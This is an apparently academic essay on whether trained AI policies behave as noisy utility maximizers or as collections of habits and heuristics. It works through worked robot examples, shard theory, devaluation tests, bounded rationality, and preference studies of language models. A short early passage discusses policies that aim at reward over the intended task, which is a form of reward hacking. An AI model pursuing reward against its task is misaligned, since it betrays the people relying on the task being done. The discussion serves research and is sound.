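People who describe policies as bundles of heuristics and habits think reward strengthens whatever the network was computing just before the reward arrived. On their view, training therefore produces many separate responses, each tied to the kind of situation in which it led to reward. They think the argument from training objectives is wrong to treat reward as a ranking of outcomes that the trained policy acquires.

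### What reward does to a policy

Policy-gradient methods are a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. In the simplest of them, the policy takes an action a in a situation s and earns a reward R, and the weights move by

η · R · ∇ log π(a|s),

where η is a small step size. The gradient points in the direction that makes a more likely in s, and the reward only scales the step. The network doesn't have to receive R as an input, predict it or represent it anywhere.

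Suppose the delivery robot can use a left or a right corridor. It goes left with probability p and earns a reward of 1 for arriving on time. If its only weight is the log-odds of going left, a rewarded trip on the left raises that weight by η(1 − p), and a rewarded trip on the right lowers it by ηp. If 90% of trips on the left and 60% of trips on the right arrive on time, the average change is

η[p · 0.9 · (1 − p) − (1 − p) · 0.6 · p] = 0.3 · η · p(1 − p).

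The push favors the better corridor, as defenders of noisy maximization would expect. But its size also depends on how often the robot already goes left. It is 0.075η for a robot that goes left half the time and about 0.003η for one that does so 1% of the time. A robot that never goes left gets no push, however good the left corridor is.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines this dependence in small language models trained from scratch on puzzle games. An ideal Bayesian player produced the training games, so the right response to each failure is known exactly. Before reinforcement learning, the models abandoned a failing action about as often as the Bayesian player did. Whether reinforcement learning made them more likely to persist with failing actions depended on how often the right action already succeeded under the starting model, and on how much experience of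 that success the training provided.

In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner argues more broadly that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. For example, a robot that earns reward for putting litter in a bin is processing images of litter when the update comes, so the update strengthens something like "if there is litter ahead, grab it". It strengthens "do whatever raises the reward" only if a computation of that kind was already contributing to the robot's choices. Turner also rejects the argument that selecting for reward must produce agents that want reward, because this selects just as strongly for everything that accompanied reward in training, such as litter ending up in bins.

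Critics replied that when the reward and the task favor different actions, a policy that aims at reward will score higher than one that aims at the task, and that gradient descent tends to find higher-scoring policies. How much this matters depends on whether training includes such situations and whether the policy ever tries the reward-seeking action in them. Turner conceded one point in 2025, writing that he had not realized that language models might already have thoughts about reward, learned from text, when reinforcement learning begins.

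*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* separates the essay's claim about training from a claim about the finished policy. It fully accepts that an agent's behavior depends on the details of training, not on the reward function alone. It leaves open whether the trained agent has any internal score to maximize, and notes that some algorithms, such as MuZero, do search for actions with a high predicted value.

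A policy can also be indifferent to reward but maximize something else. The litter robot might choose actions by how much litter they put in bins, with some random error. Turner expected training to produce agents that intelligently steer toward outcomes like this. Quintin Pope said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that if GPT-4 has goals, they don't include minimizing the prediction loss it was trained on, barring a very odd prompt. A defender of noisy maximization can accept all this and look for a utility function other than the training objective.

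### Shards

The disagreement with noisy maximization comes from shard theory, which Pope and Turner developed together, at first as an account of human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research center where Turner then worked, describes values as influences on decisions, built by past reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "friendship shard", which affects decisions when friends are around or come to mind.

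*Disentangling Shard Theory* defines a shard in a trained agent as a set of computations that helped steer the agent toward a similar kind of reward in the past. Because the definition refers to past reward, a shard can remain after the reward stops. If engineers replaced the reward function with one that always returned zero, some algorithms would stop changing the weights, and the agent would keep behaving as it did before.

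The same essay compares the result to a forest. In each tree, the trunk is an action that led directly to reward, the branches are actions that led to the trunk, and later training adds twigs further out. Such an agent only needs to respond appropriately to its current situation, without considering the final outcome. Actions that were useful as means during training may then work like ends. A delivery robot trained mostly on long routes might take the spare battery whenever it passes the shelf, even on a short route where the detour makes it late.

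At the other extreme, the essay describes an agent that models the world and searches for plans that would lead to good outcomes. Its author finds it hard to see how plain policy-gradient training would build such a search step by step, but doesn't rule it out. Some versions of shard theory also include planning, with shards favoring or opposing candidate plans. So whether a network plans doesn't determine whether it has shards or a single utility function. That depends on whether the same ranking of outcomes governs its plans in every context.

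### Fresh calculation and stored answers

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways to arrive at a good action. A direct optimizer works out the answer when the situation comes up. If Q(s, a) is the expected value of action a in situation s, it computes the action with the highest Q(s, a) on the spot, perhaps by searching through possible futures. An amortized optimizer has done its work in advance. Training picks parameters φ that make a function f_φ give good answers on a set of past situations, by minimizing

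Σ loss(f_φ(sᵢ), aᵢ),

where aᵢ is a good action for situation sᵢ. When a new situation comes up, the system just evaluates f_φ(s). The term comes from accounting, since the cost of training is spread over all later uses. *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* says such methods can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem separately.

In chess, a search program with enough computation can play well knowing only the rules, while Millidge estimates that an amortized player would have to train on millions of games. With unlimited computation, the search program finds the best move, but the amortized player only becomes a perfect model of the solutions in its training data. He thinks shard theory mainly describes amortized agents, which repeat and generalize behavior that earned reward in the past.

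On familiar problems, a direct optimizer and an amortized one can be impossible to tell apart from outside. If the robot has stored the best answer for every route in the building, it chooses as a maximizer would. The two can behave differently when something changes that the stored answers don't cover, such as the location of the loading dock. A direct optimizer with an up-to-date map heads for the new dock, but whether an amortized one does depends on how well its training generalizes. So we can't determine from how a network computes its actions whether "noisy maximizer" describes its behavior, though we can get some idea of where the description is likely to fail.

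### Rules that stop at the first useful cue

A stored answer may be a simple rule. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed one called take-the-best in 1996 to model how people judge, for example, which of two cities is larger. The person goes through cues in order of validity, meaning how often each cue is right when it distinguishes the two options. They decide by the first cue that distinguishes the options and ignore the rest. Such rules are called lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

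Suppose the robot uses such a rule to choose a corridor:

| Cue, in order | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Is the way clear? | yes | yes |
| Is it the usual route? | no | yes |
| Does it pass the spare battery? | yes | no |
| Does it pass a charging point? | yes | no |

The corridors tie on the first cue and the second cue favors the right corridor, so the robot goes right. It never uses the last two cues, which both favor the left, so putting ten batteries on the shelf wouldn't change its choice.

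A utility function can imitate take-the-best. If the four cues are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, the left corridor scores 11 and the right 12, so a perfect maximizer of points also goes right. This works for every combination of answers because each cue is worth more than all the later ones together. But the points are assigned to features of the corridors, not to deliveries. The two accounts also make different predictions once choices are noisy. At a temperature of 1, the logit rule sends the robot right 73% of the time here, and 98% of the time if the corridors differ only on the second cue. Take-the-best stops at the second cue in both cases, so it predicts no such difference.

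When cues are graded, even a noiseless utility maximizer can fail to imitate a heuristic. Suppose the robot prefers the faster of two trips if it saves at least five minutes, and otherwise the trip that leaves more charge. Trip A takes 10 minutes and leaves 50% charge, B takes 14 and leaves 60%, and C takes 18 and leaves 70%. The robot prefers B to A and C to B, because each gap in time is under five minutes. But it prefers A to C, because A saves eight minutes. These preferences form a cycle, so the robot isn't maximizing any utility function over the trips.

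### Lowering the value of an outcome

Animal psychologists can test for habits from behavior alone. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the standard test. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then pairs the pellets with an injection that makes the rat sick, without involving the lever. When the rat returns to the lever, it gets no pellets, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing does. The pressing depended on the pellet's value if the rat now presses less, and is a habit if the rat presses as much as before even though it would refuse a pellet. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* uses a gentler method, letting mice drink their fill of the flavor they had worked for. After limited training, the mice pressed less than on days when they had filled up on another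 flavor.

*Predictive representations* (2024) relates the test to reinforcement learning. It compares a goal-directed animal to a model-based learner, which predicts an action's outcome and then evaluates that outcome, and a habitual animal to a model-free learner, which has stored how much reward the action has brought. On one account, long training favors the stored values because they become more reliable than the model's noisy simulations.

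Practice alone doesn't always produce a habit, though. In experiments by Bouton and his colleagues, rats earned pellets for pressing a lever during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and over a thousand rewarded presses, they still pressed less once the pellets had lost their value, so their pressing was still goal-directed. Other procedures can produce a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. Habits did form when every tone brought a pellet, but not when only half did. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to their behavior once the reward is predictable. He also reports that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can restore goal-directed behavior, so a habit may suppress it without erasing it.

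Habits may be harder to produce than the theory suggests. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies, actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. Five attempts to create habits in healthy people by overtraining also failed, according to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026). So we can't assume that a network has formed habits just because it was trained for a long time.

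### The same test for a network

Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of the experiment for an artificial agent, to study compulsive behavior, but have not run it. The agent learns by trial and error which response to each cue earns which outcome. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains much longer. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and tests both copies without feedback.

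Suppose the robot has learned that parcels at the north dock are worth 1 and those at the south dock 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the logit rule sends it north 99.3% of the time. If the north dock's parcels become worthless, the utility difference changes from +0.5 to −0.5, and a noisy maximizer should go north only 0.7% of the time, even before retraining. A robot acting purely from habit would still go north 99.3% of the time until it relearned.

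The robot's persistence is informative only if it can detect the change, since a network with fixed weights and unchanged input has no way to respond to it. The robot must also know which corridor leads to which dock and be able to reach the other one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a separate test of what the agent knows about outcomes. Where they can identify a pathway from cue to response inside the network, they would also switch it off, which should make the agent sensitive to the outcome again if the behavior is a habit.

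A language model might also be imitating habits it has read about. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber suggest describing the training history in words to a copy of the model that never underwent it. If that copy behaves the same way, the behavior doesn't show that training built a habit.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an agent plans, either. The agent could store how often each outcome follows from its current situation and multiply those frequencies by the outcomes' present values. As *Predictive representations* points out, early devaluation studies changed only the rewards, so this method explains their results as well as planning does. An experimenter can tell the two explanations apart only by changing where actions lead, for instance by swapping the corridors to the two docks.

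Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, ran something close to the devaluation test on language models, but changed the goal instead of the value of one outcome. They took recorded situations from text-based household tasks, science tasks and online shopping, and replaced each task description with one that made the recorded next action wrong. If the original task was to buy a blue item and the new task is to buy a red one, choosing blue counts as repeating the recorded action. They tested seven models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 458 such cases, before and during fine-tuning on recorded actions.

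Before fine-tuning, the models repeated the old action in at most 10% of responses. After 800 training steps, they did so more often in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. On household tasks, the rate rose from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 6% to 55% for Ministral-8B, the only combination in which it exceeded half. Teaching a model to restate the task before acting didn't eliminate the repeats. In one example, a model correctly restated that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the one it was holding in a drawer.

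These repeats are systematic departures, because the usual next action predicts the wrong choice, and the habit account explains them better than random error does. Still, in most cases the models did not repeat the old action, so the task description clearly affected their choices. The main experiment also trained models to imitate recorded actions, without reward. Liu and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on only one model, Qwen3-4B, and its repeats also rose in all three environments. The measure covers only the next action, and a model could sometimes correct a wrong action later.

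### Can separate influences add up to one utility function?

Critics of shard theory point out that an agent made of separate influences can still behave coherently. Suppose seeing the battery pushes the robot toward taking it with strength 3 on long routes and 1 on short ones, while time pressure always pushes against taking it with strength 2. The robot takes the battery on long routes and leaves it on short ones, as the maximizer does. Training could also reinforce an agent's tendency to check its choices for consistency, which would be one more influence.

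This seems right, so finding many separate influences or a stored rule inside a network doesn't refute the maximizer description. But the influences may not still balance in new situations, because training set their strengths only where they competed. An experimenter can combine cues that never occurred together in training and see whether the robot still trades time against charge at the same rate. A noisy maximizer of on-time deliveries should change that rate only if the new combination affects the chance of arriving on time.

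A second criticism is that heuristics can describe any policy, because assigning one to each situation reproduces any possible behavior, just as defining utility as the logarithm of the choice probability does. *Disentangling Shard Theory* raises a version of this problem. It finds the definition of a shard so broad for ordinary policy-gradient agents that it is hard to derive predictions that are both non-obvious and falsifiable. It also reports Turner's admission that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake.

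As with utility functions, the remedy is to predict behavior in situations not used to find the heuristics. Whoever proposes the heuristics first has to name a small set of them and the cues that trigger them. Take-the-best meets this standard once the order of the cues is fixed. So does the habit account, which predicts that a behavior can persist after its outcome loses value. The claim that a policy contains shards doesn't meet it until someone specifies the shards.

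More capable systems might also stop relying on stored responses. *Disentangling Shard Theory* suggests that an agent which plans well toward a few outcomes could unlearn its older heuristics, since these would become irrelevant or even reduce its reward. Training can work against habits. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning that kept the recorded response sensitive to the task description, Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

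Millidge expects a mixture of stored answers and planning, because stored answers take much less computation, though he says he is very uncertain. AlphaGo already combined the two by using learned judgments to guide its search, and he regards a language model's written reasoning as a basic form of planning. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a trained agent with two policies, one of which is under pressure to stay simple. With certain settings, the simple policy showed a habit-like pattern and the other showed a planning-like one.

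The evidence on scale is mixed. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen3 models on household tasks. After fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model repeated the old action in 18.9% of responses, and the 8-billion-parameter model did so in 14.3%. They also gave models a meaningless string in place of the task and let them ask what the task was. On science tasks, the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 63% of responses and Qwen3-8B in under 4%. But on shopping tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol asked only 5% of the time and otherwise carried on. Carrying on could be a habit or a sensible guess at the task from the actions already taken, and this experiment can't distinguish the two. Replacing the task with a different one would, but Liu and colleagues did that only with the smaller models.

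## The case for bounded rationality: departures shaped by limited resources

A robot that keeps to its usual corridor may have formed a habit, or it may be making good use of a small memory. Proponents of bounded rationality favor the second kind of explanation, which implies that anyone who knows the agent's limits should be able to predict its mistakes.

### Good enough, or too close to tell apart

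Herbert Simon doubted that real agents could carry out the calculations that maximizing expected utility requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of chess, where calculating the best move exactly would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. He proposed that agents instead satisfice, examining options one at a time and taking the first that reaches a preset aspiration level.

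Satisficing can be the best strategy when checking options takes time. Suppose the delivery robot can check any number of corridors, and each corridor's chance of an on-time arrival is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each check uses time worth 0.005. If the best corridor so far has a chance of z, one more check improves on it by (1 − z)²/2 on average. This gain equals the value of the time used when z is 0.9, so the robot should take the first corridor that reaches 0.9. If each check uses time worth 0.02, this threshold, called the aspiration level, falls to 0.8. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, cite a more general proof that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is optimal for certain problems where gathering information uses resources.

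A robot that happens to check a corridor with a 0.91 chance of success will take it, even if the next corridor has a 0.99 chance. An observer who knows the order of the checks can predict this, so it is a systematic departure from the best action. But no other rule would do better on average if each check used the same resources.

Another limit is that an agent may be unable to tell similar options apart. R. Duncan Luce, whose condition on choice probabilities leads to the logit rule, also studied preferences with a threshold, which he called semiorders. The agent prefers x to y only if u(x) is greater than u(y) by more than a fixed amount d, and otherwise it is indifferent. Let d be 0.05, and suppose the robot can choose among three routes:

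- route A, with a 0.90 chance of arriving on time
- route B, with a 0.93 chance
- route C, with a 0.96 chance

The robot is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, because each pair differs by only 0.03. But it prefers C to A, because they differ by 0.06. Its indifference is therefore not transitive, and no expected-utility function represents these preferences exactly, although a utility function generated them. Its strict preferences never form a cycle, unlike those of the robot that chose by battery charge whenever two trips took about the same time.

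A semiorder can look like the preferential gap in Thornley's example, where a person has no preference between the wedding album and the egg, with or without an extra dollar. A threshold d can explain this if the album's utility lies between those of the egg alone and the egg with the dollar. An experimenter can rule out this explanation by adding a second dollar. If the person notices each dollar, the egg with two dollars is better than the egg alone by more than 2d, so the album can't be within d of both. Someone who still has no preference between the album and any of the three eggs has a real preferential gap.

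The threshold doesn't determine what the robot does when it is indifferent. If it flips a coin, it chooses B over A half the time and C over A every time. Under a logit rule with a temperature of 0.1, it would instead choose B over A 57% of the time and C over A 65% of the time, because the rule responds to every difference, however small.

### The best rule an agent can run

Satisficing and thresholds are particular proposals about what limited agents do. Lieder and Griffiths offer a general method for deriving such proposals, called resource-rational analysis. It builds on a definition from artificial intelligence, under which a program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program that the machine can run does better. The analyst therefore looks for the best decision rule instead of the best action. In a simplified form, the resource-rational rule is the h that maximizes

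E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h],

where h ranges over the rules that the agent is able to run. The cost covers the time and other resources that the rule takes away from later decisions.

Suppose the robot can take its usual corridor without thinking, with a 0.90 chance of arriving on time, or compare all the corridors and find one with a 0.95 chance. If comparing carries a penalty of 0.03 on a quiet day, its net value is 0.92 and the robot should compare. If the penalty rises to 0.08 in a rush, the net value falls to 0.87 and the robot should take the usual corridor. The account predicts both the simple rule and when the robot will drop it, which a list of heuristics doesn't do.

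The robot doesn't have to calculate any of this. Lieder and Griffiths argue that people rarely solve such problems themselves, because evolution and learning have already found good rules for most decisions. For a neural policy, training would have to find those rules. Lieder and Griffiths also define a weaker standard, under which the rule only has to be the best one given the limited information available about the environment, and they don't expect people to meet even that standard perfectly.

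The analysis has five steps. The researcher states the problem that the agent has to solve, assumes a set of possible algorithms and the resources each one uses, finds the algorithm that best balances accuracy and resource use, and compares its predictions with data. If the predictions don't match the data, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the process.

### When information has a price

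*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applies this kind of reasoning to an agent that doesn't know what its options are worth but can gather information before choosing. The agent may ask any questions, in as much detail as it likes, but asking them lowers its utility by an amount that depends only on how much the answers reduce its uncertainty, measured by entropy. This amount is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the agent would need.

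An agent that chooses well never pays to distinguish two situations in which it would do the same thing. The cost can therefore be calculated from how strongly the choice depends on the situation. Let v_i be the value of option i in a situation v, and let G(v) be the probability of that situation. Let P_i(v) be the probability of choosing i there, and let P⁰_i be the average of P_i(v) over all situations. If λ is the price of information, the agent maximizes

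Σ G(v) Σ P_i(v) · [v_i − λ log(P_i(v)/P⁰_i)],

where the outer sum is over situations and the inner one over options. The average of log(P_i(v)/P⁰_i) is called the mutual information between situation and choice. It is zero if the agent behaves the same way in every situation.

Changing P_i(v) also changes the average P⁰_i, but when we take the derivative, the extra terms cancel and leave

G(v) · [v_i − λ log(P_i(v)/P⁰_i)].

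Because the probabilities in each situation must add up to one, this derivative has to be the same for every option the agent uses there. It follows that

P_i(v) = P⁰_i · exp(v_i/λ) / Σ P⁰_j · exp(v_j/λ), summing over every option j.

This is a logit rule with temperature λ, weighted by how often the agent chooses each option on average. It has the same form as the optimum of reference-penalized training, except that the agent's own average behavior replaces the fixed reference policy. If nothing distinguishes the options in advance, the weights are equal and the formula becomes the plain logit rule.

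Suppose that on any day exactly one of two corridors is clear, and the robot has to pay to find out which. The clear corridor is worth 1 and the blocked one 0. Let λ be 0.72, so that exp(1/λ) is about 4. Solving for the average probabilities gives the following behavior in four buildings, assuming that the robot has adapted to each:

| Days when left is clear | Goes left on average | Goes left when only right is clear |
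|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 67% | 33% |
| 70% | 83% | 56% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

In the last building, the robot no longer checks, because going left is correct often enough. A plain logit rule with the same temperature would send it the wrong way 20% of the time in every building. The inattentive robot errs toward the corridor that is usually clear, so its mistakes have a pattern even though the formula contains a softmax.

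Rational inattention also changes what we can conclude when adding an option alters an agent's choices. Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive agent ignores a duplicate it knows to be worth the same as an existing option, so painting half the red buses blue doesn't raise the total share of people who take a bus. They also show that adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which no random-utility model allows.

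For example, suppose the robot can take a ramp worth 0.65 or a lift that is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, each with probability 1/2. At λ = 1, checking the lift isn't worthwhile, so the robot always takes the ramp. Now suppose it can also try to repair the lift, which is worth 5 if the lift is broken and −5 if it isn't. The lift's condition now matters much more, so the robot checks. It takes the lift when it finds that the lift works, so the lift's share of choices rises from zero to about 50%. This violates regularity, which is evidence against the robot being a noisy maximizer, but the robot still pursues the same outcomes.

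### A limit on how much the policy can depend on the situation

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, derive almost the same formula from a limit on memory. Their agent can see which situation it is in but can't store a separate response for each one. They define a policy's complexity as the mutual information between situations and actions, and they cap it. A robot that does the same thing everywhere has a complexity of zero, while one that always picks the correct corridor of two, when each is equally likely to be correct, has a complexity of one bit.

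The best policy within the limit is

π(a|s) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, a) + log P(a)),

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward of action a in situation s, P(a) is how often the agent takes a across all situations, and β grows with the agent's capacity. When β is small, log P(a) dominates and the agent tends to repeat its most common action whatever the situation. This looks like a habit, but it comes from making the best use of limited memory.

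Lai and Gershman tested this on 200 people, who learned by trial and error which of three keys earned a reward for each of three images. In one condition, two of the images each had two keys that always earned a reward, and one of these keys worked for all three images. A noisy maximizer should use two equally good keys equally often, but people preferred the key that worked for all three images. In another condition, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made mistakes on the rarer images, they favored the key that was right for the common image over another key that earned equally little reward.

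They also cut the time for each response from two seconds to one. As predicted, people's choices depended less on the image, and they chose the frequently correct key more often on the image with a different best key. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with or without a separate working memory, doesn't predict this bias. But the effects were modest, the smallest being about 0.15 standard deviations. Many versions of the compression model fitted the data almost equally well, so these results support the general idea more than any particular version.

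### Which limits a neural network has

A network has a fixed number of parameters, so there are policies it can't represent. It also performs a limited amount of computation for each output. A language model can partly get around this limit on computation by writing out its reasoning, because each additional token brings another round of computation.

Training data are limited too, which can produce something like Luce's threshold. To learn that one route succeeds 93% of the time and another 90%, the robot would need about 690 trips on each before the expected difference was twice its standard error. If the better route succeeded 96% of the time instead, about 140 trips on each would be enough.

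The idea that using information takes up limited resources often applies to neural networks only by analogy. A person who studies a timetable spends time and effort on it, but a standard network does the same amount of computation for an input whether its output depends on one cue or on fifty. Using more cues carries no penalty unless the developers add one, for example by penalizing long reasoning. A network also doesn't get tired or have other things to do with its time.

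Policy complexity isn't a good measure of a network's size. A robot that takes a different action in each of a thousand equally common rooms has a policy complexity of about ten bits, though a simple table could store the policy. A robot that goes left if an even number of doors are open, and right otherwise, has a complexity of at most one bit, though counting the open doors in a camera image may take a lot of computation. Before applying the compression formula to a network, we'd need evidence that the network's limits make situation-dependent behavior harder to produce.

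If a limit causes a departure from utility maximization, relaxing that limit should reduce the departure. In the experiment by Liu, Lin and colleagues on household tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model repeated outdated actions more often than the 8-billion-parameter one, which gives little support to the idea that too few parameters cause the departure. A defender of bounded rationality could answer that the limit was the training data, not the number of parameters. That may be right, but if the defender can always name another limit, no result will count against the position.

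### Can a cost be fitted to anything?

The main objection to bounded rationality is that we can make any behavior optimal by inventing a suitable resource limit. For example, the robot that usually collects its spare battery on Tuesdays and rarely on other days is making the best use of its resources if we assume that thinking about batteries takes a lot of effort except on Tuesdays. This assumption explains nothing, and neither did defining the utility of an action as the logarithm of its probability.

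The same problem affects the formal models. Matějka and McKay's result assumes an entropy-based information cost. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the modeler can choose other information costs, a rationally inattentive agent with fixed prior beliefs can reproduce the choices of any random-utility model with additive shocks. Random-utility models can fit almost anything when the shocks are unrestricted, as Haile and colleagues proved for games. So a good fit in a single setting is weak evidence that an agent is economizing on information.

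The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older disagreement about what these models are for. Many economists treat a boundedly rational agent as a utility maximizer with explicit constraints. Following Milton Friedman, they may say only that the agent behaves as if it were solving the constrained problem. Simon wanted to know how the agent searches, when it stops and how it combines what it finds, because he thought this would lead to better predictions. His questions seem more useful for a trained policy, since an as-if model fitted to familiar situations may fail in new ones.

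Defenders can answer the objection by measuring the costs independently, or by fitting them in one setting and predicting behavior in another. In the corridor table, for example, an experimenter could estimate λ in the building where each corridor is clear half the time, then use it to predict behavior in the other three. Once λ is fixed, the entropy-based model has no free parameters. If the robot still went the wrong way 20% of the time after adapting to the 70% building, the model would be wrong and the plain logit rule would be right.

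Bounded-optimal models of people have sometimes failed such tests. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people judge, for example, whether more dots are moving left or right. Waiting longer makes each answer more accurate but leaves time for fewer answers. Researchers could therefore calculate how much evidence would earn the most reward per unit of time, and they found that people gathered more than this amount.

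Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, looked for a single form of mental cost that would work across four experiments. In each experiment, 97 to 153 people matched keys to images. The experiments varied the pause between trials, the number of images or the size of the reward. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting the data. As predicted, choices depended more on the image when pauses were longer, when there were more images and when the reward was larger.

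They then compared three models, which had no penalty for policy complexity, a penalty proportional to complexity, or a quadratic penalty. The model without a penalty predicted much more complex policies than people used. The quadratic penalty fitted best in all four experiments. This is better evidence than if the best-fitting penalty had differed between experiments, but the researchers chose the penalty models after seeing the behavior.

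One condition also shows how the objection can apply in practice. Its rewards were so small that the model predicted people would make no effort. They did make an effort, so Liu and colleagues assumed that people valued being right and raised the model's reward for a correct answer to 75% of its value in the high-reward condition. That assumption is plausible, but they added it to the model after its prediction had failed.

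Neural networks suit such tests better in one respect, because developers can count their parameters and computation, change one resource while holding the others fixed, and change the stakes. Suppose each bit of information the robot uses in the 70% building reduces its utility by a fixed amount. If the value of every delivery doubles, the robot should adapt by going left less often when only the right corridor is clear, with the rate falling from 56% to about 14%. If the robot has a fixed capacity for information and already uses all of it, the rate should stay the same. Some training programs rescale rewards to a standard size, so an experimenter would have to turn that off first, or the two explanations would predict the same result.

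## Whether one fitted utility predicts a language model's choices across menus and tasks

Researchers can fairly easily fit a utility function to a language model's choices in one setting and test it in another, because they can give the same model thousands of choices, each in a fresh conversation, and then change the menu or the task. The fitted function should at least predict more choices of the kind used to fit it. If it describes the model's preferences, it should also predict what the model does when researchers add an option, offer an outcome as a reward, or put the model in a game.

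### Choices between two described outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two briefly described outcomes they would prefer, and told them to answer only A or B. The 500 outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers asked about pairs in both orders and counted how often the models chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a procedure that selects the comparisons likely to be most informative.

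They then fitted Thurstone's model, but gave every outcome its own variance as well as its own average utility. The standard deviation of the difference between two outcomes' utilities is the square root of the sum of their variances. If two averages differ by 1 and each outcome has a variance of 1/2, the outcome with the higher average should be chosen 84% of the time.

This description would have failed if language models had stable cycles, usually picking x over y, y over z and z over x, because it predicts that the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time. If a model decided each pair by a coin flip, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and a single set of utilities fitted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language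 models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and held some choices back for testing. They fitted separate utilities for each model in each of four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in a particular group. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain.

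This is good evidence of a stable ranking, but fitted utilities could reach 94% accuracy while containing no information about small differences in utility. Suppose they predict perfectly when two outcomes are more than 6% of the ranking apart, and no better than a coin flip when the outcomes are closer. They would still be right on about 94% of randomly drawn pairs.

Heuristics can also produce a low rate of cycles. Take-the-best never produces a cycle when its cues are yes-or-no questions, so a model that ranked outcomes by a few such cues would pass the test too. The decisiveness of larger models could reflect stronger preferences, less noise or both, because choices reveal only the ratio of utility differences to noise.

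The forced choice also hides preferential gaps. Mazeika and colleagues mention that an agent might leave some pairs undecided, but their prompt doesn't allow that answer. If a model with no preference between two outcomes picks each of them half the time, the fit assigns them equal utility. Distinguishing a gap from indifference would require improving one outcome slightly and checking whether the model then prefers it, as with Thornley's egg and album.

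Averaging over the two orders can also make a clear preference look like a near tie. Suppose a model's utilities favor x over y by 1 in log-odds, but its answers also favor whichever outcome comes first by 3. It picks x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when x comes second. The average is 55%, whereas a model with the same utilities and no order effect would pick x 73% of the time. Averaging preserves the ranking here, but it makes a predictable order effect look like noise.

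So the pairwise studies support two of the four restrictions that give the label "noisy utility maximizer" its meaning, at least for one form of question. The utilities belong to described outcomes, and one ranking holds across many pairs. But giving each outcome its own variance is looser than requiring a single temperature, and choices between two options can't show how a model chooses among three.

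### A third option that should change nothing

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so the model's next token is its choice. The output layer applies softmax to the network's scores for tokens, called logits, so this choice follows the logit rule exactly, with logits in place of utilities.

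Economists who study people see only the choices, so they have to assume a distribution for the shocks. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, researchers can read the logits directly and they know the shocks come from a random number generator. The sampling error therefore has no pattern. But the logits are scores for the letters A and B in one particular prompt, and they amount to a utility function over portfolios only if

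u_i(x) = κV_i + ζ(x).

Here u_i(x) is the logit of letter i in prompt x, V_i is the value of the portfolio that letter labels, κ is the same in every prompt, and ζ(x) shifts all the logits in prompt x equally. Any departure from this equation is a fixed response to the prompt's wording, so it recurs whenever the same prompt is repeated.

The portfolios had expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations, which measure risk, from 10% to 55%. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair twice, swapping the labels the second time. Half the difference between the two log-odds gives the preference for one portfolio over the other, because any constant preference for a label cancels out.

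After this correction, every model favored a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. Choices were also mostly transitive. When two comparisons among three portfolios implied the result of the third, the third matched in 85.7% of cases for Claude 4.5 Haiku and in every case for four other models. Claude's figure is based on 25 sampled answers per pair, because its developer doesn't reveal the logits, so some of its intransitive choices may be due to chance when portfolios were nearly tied.

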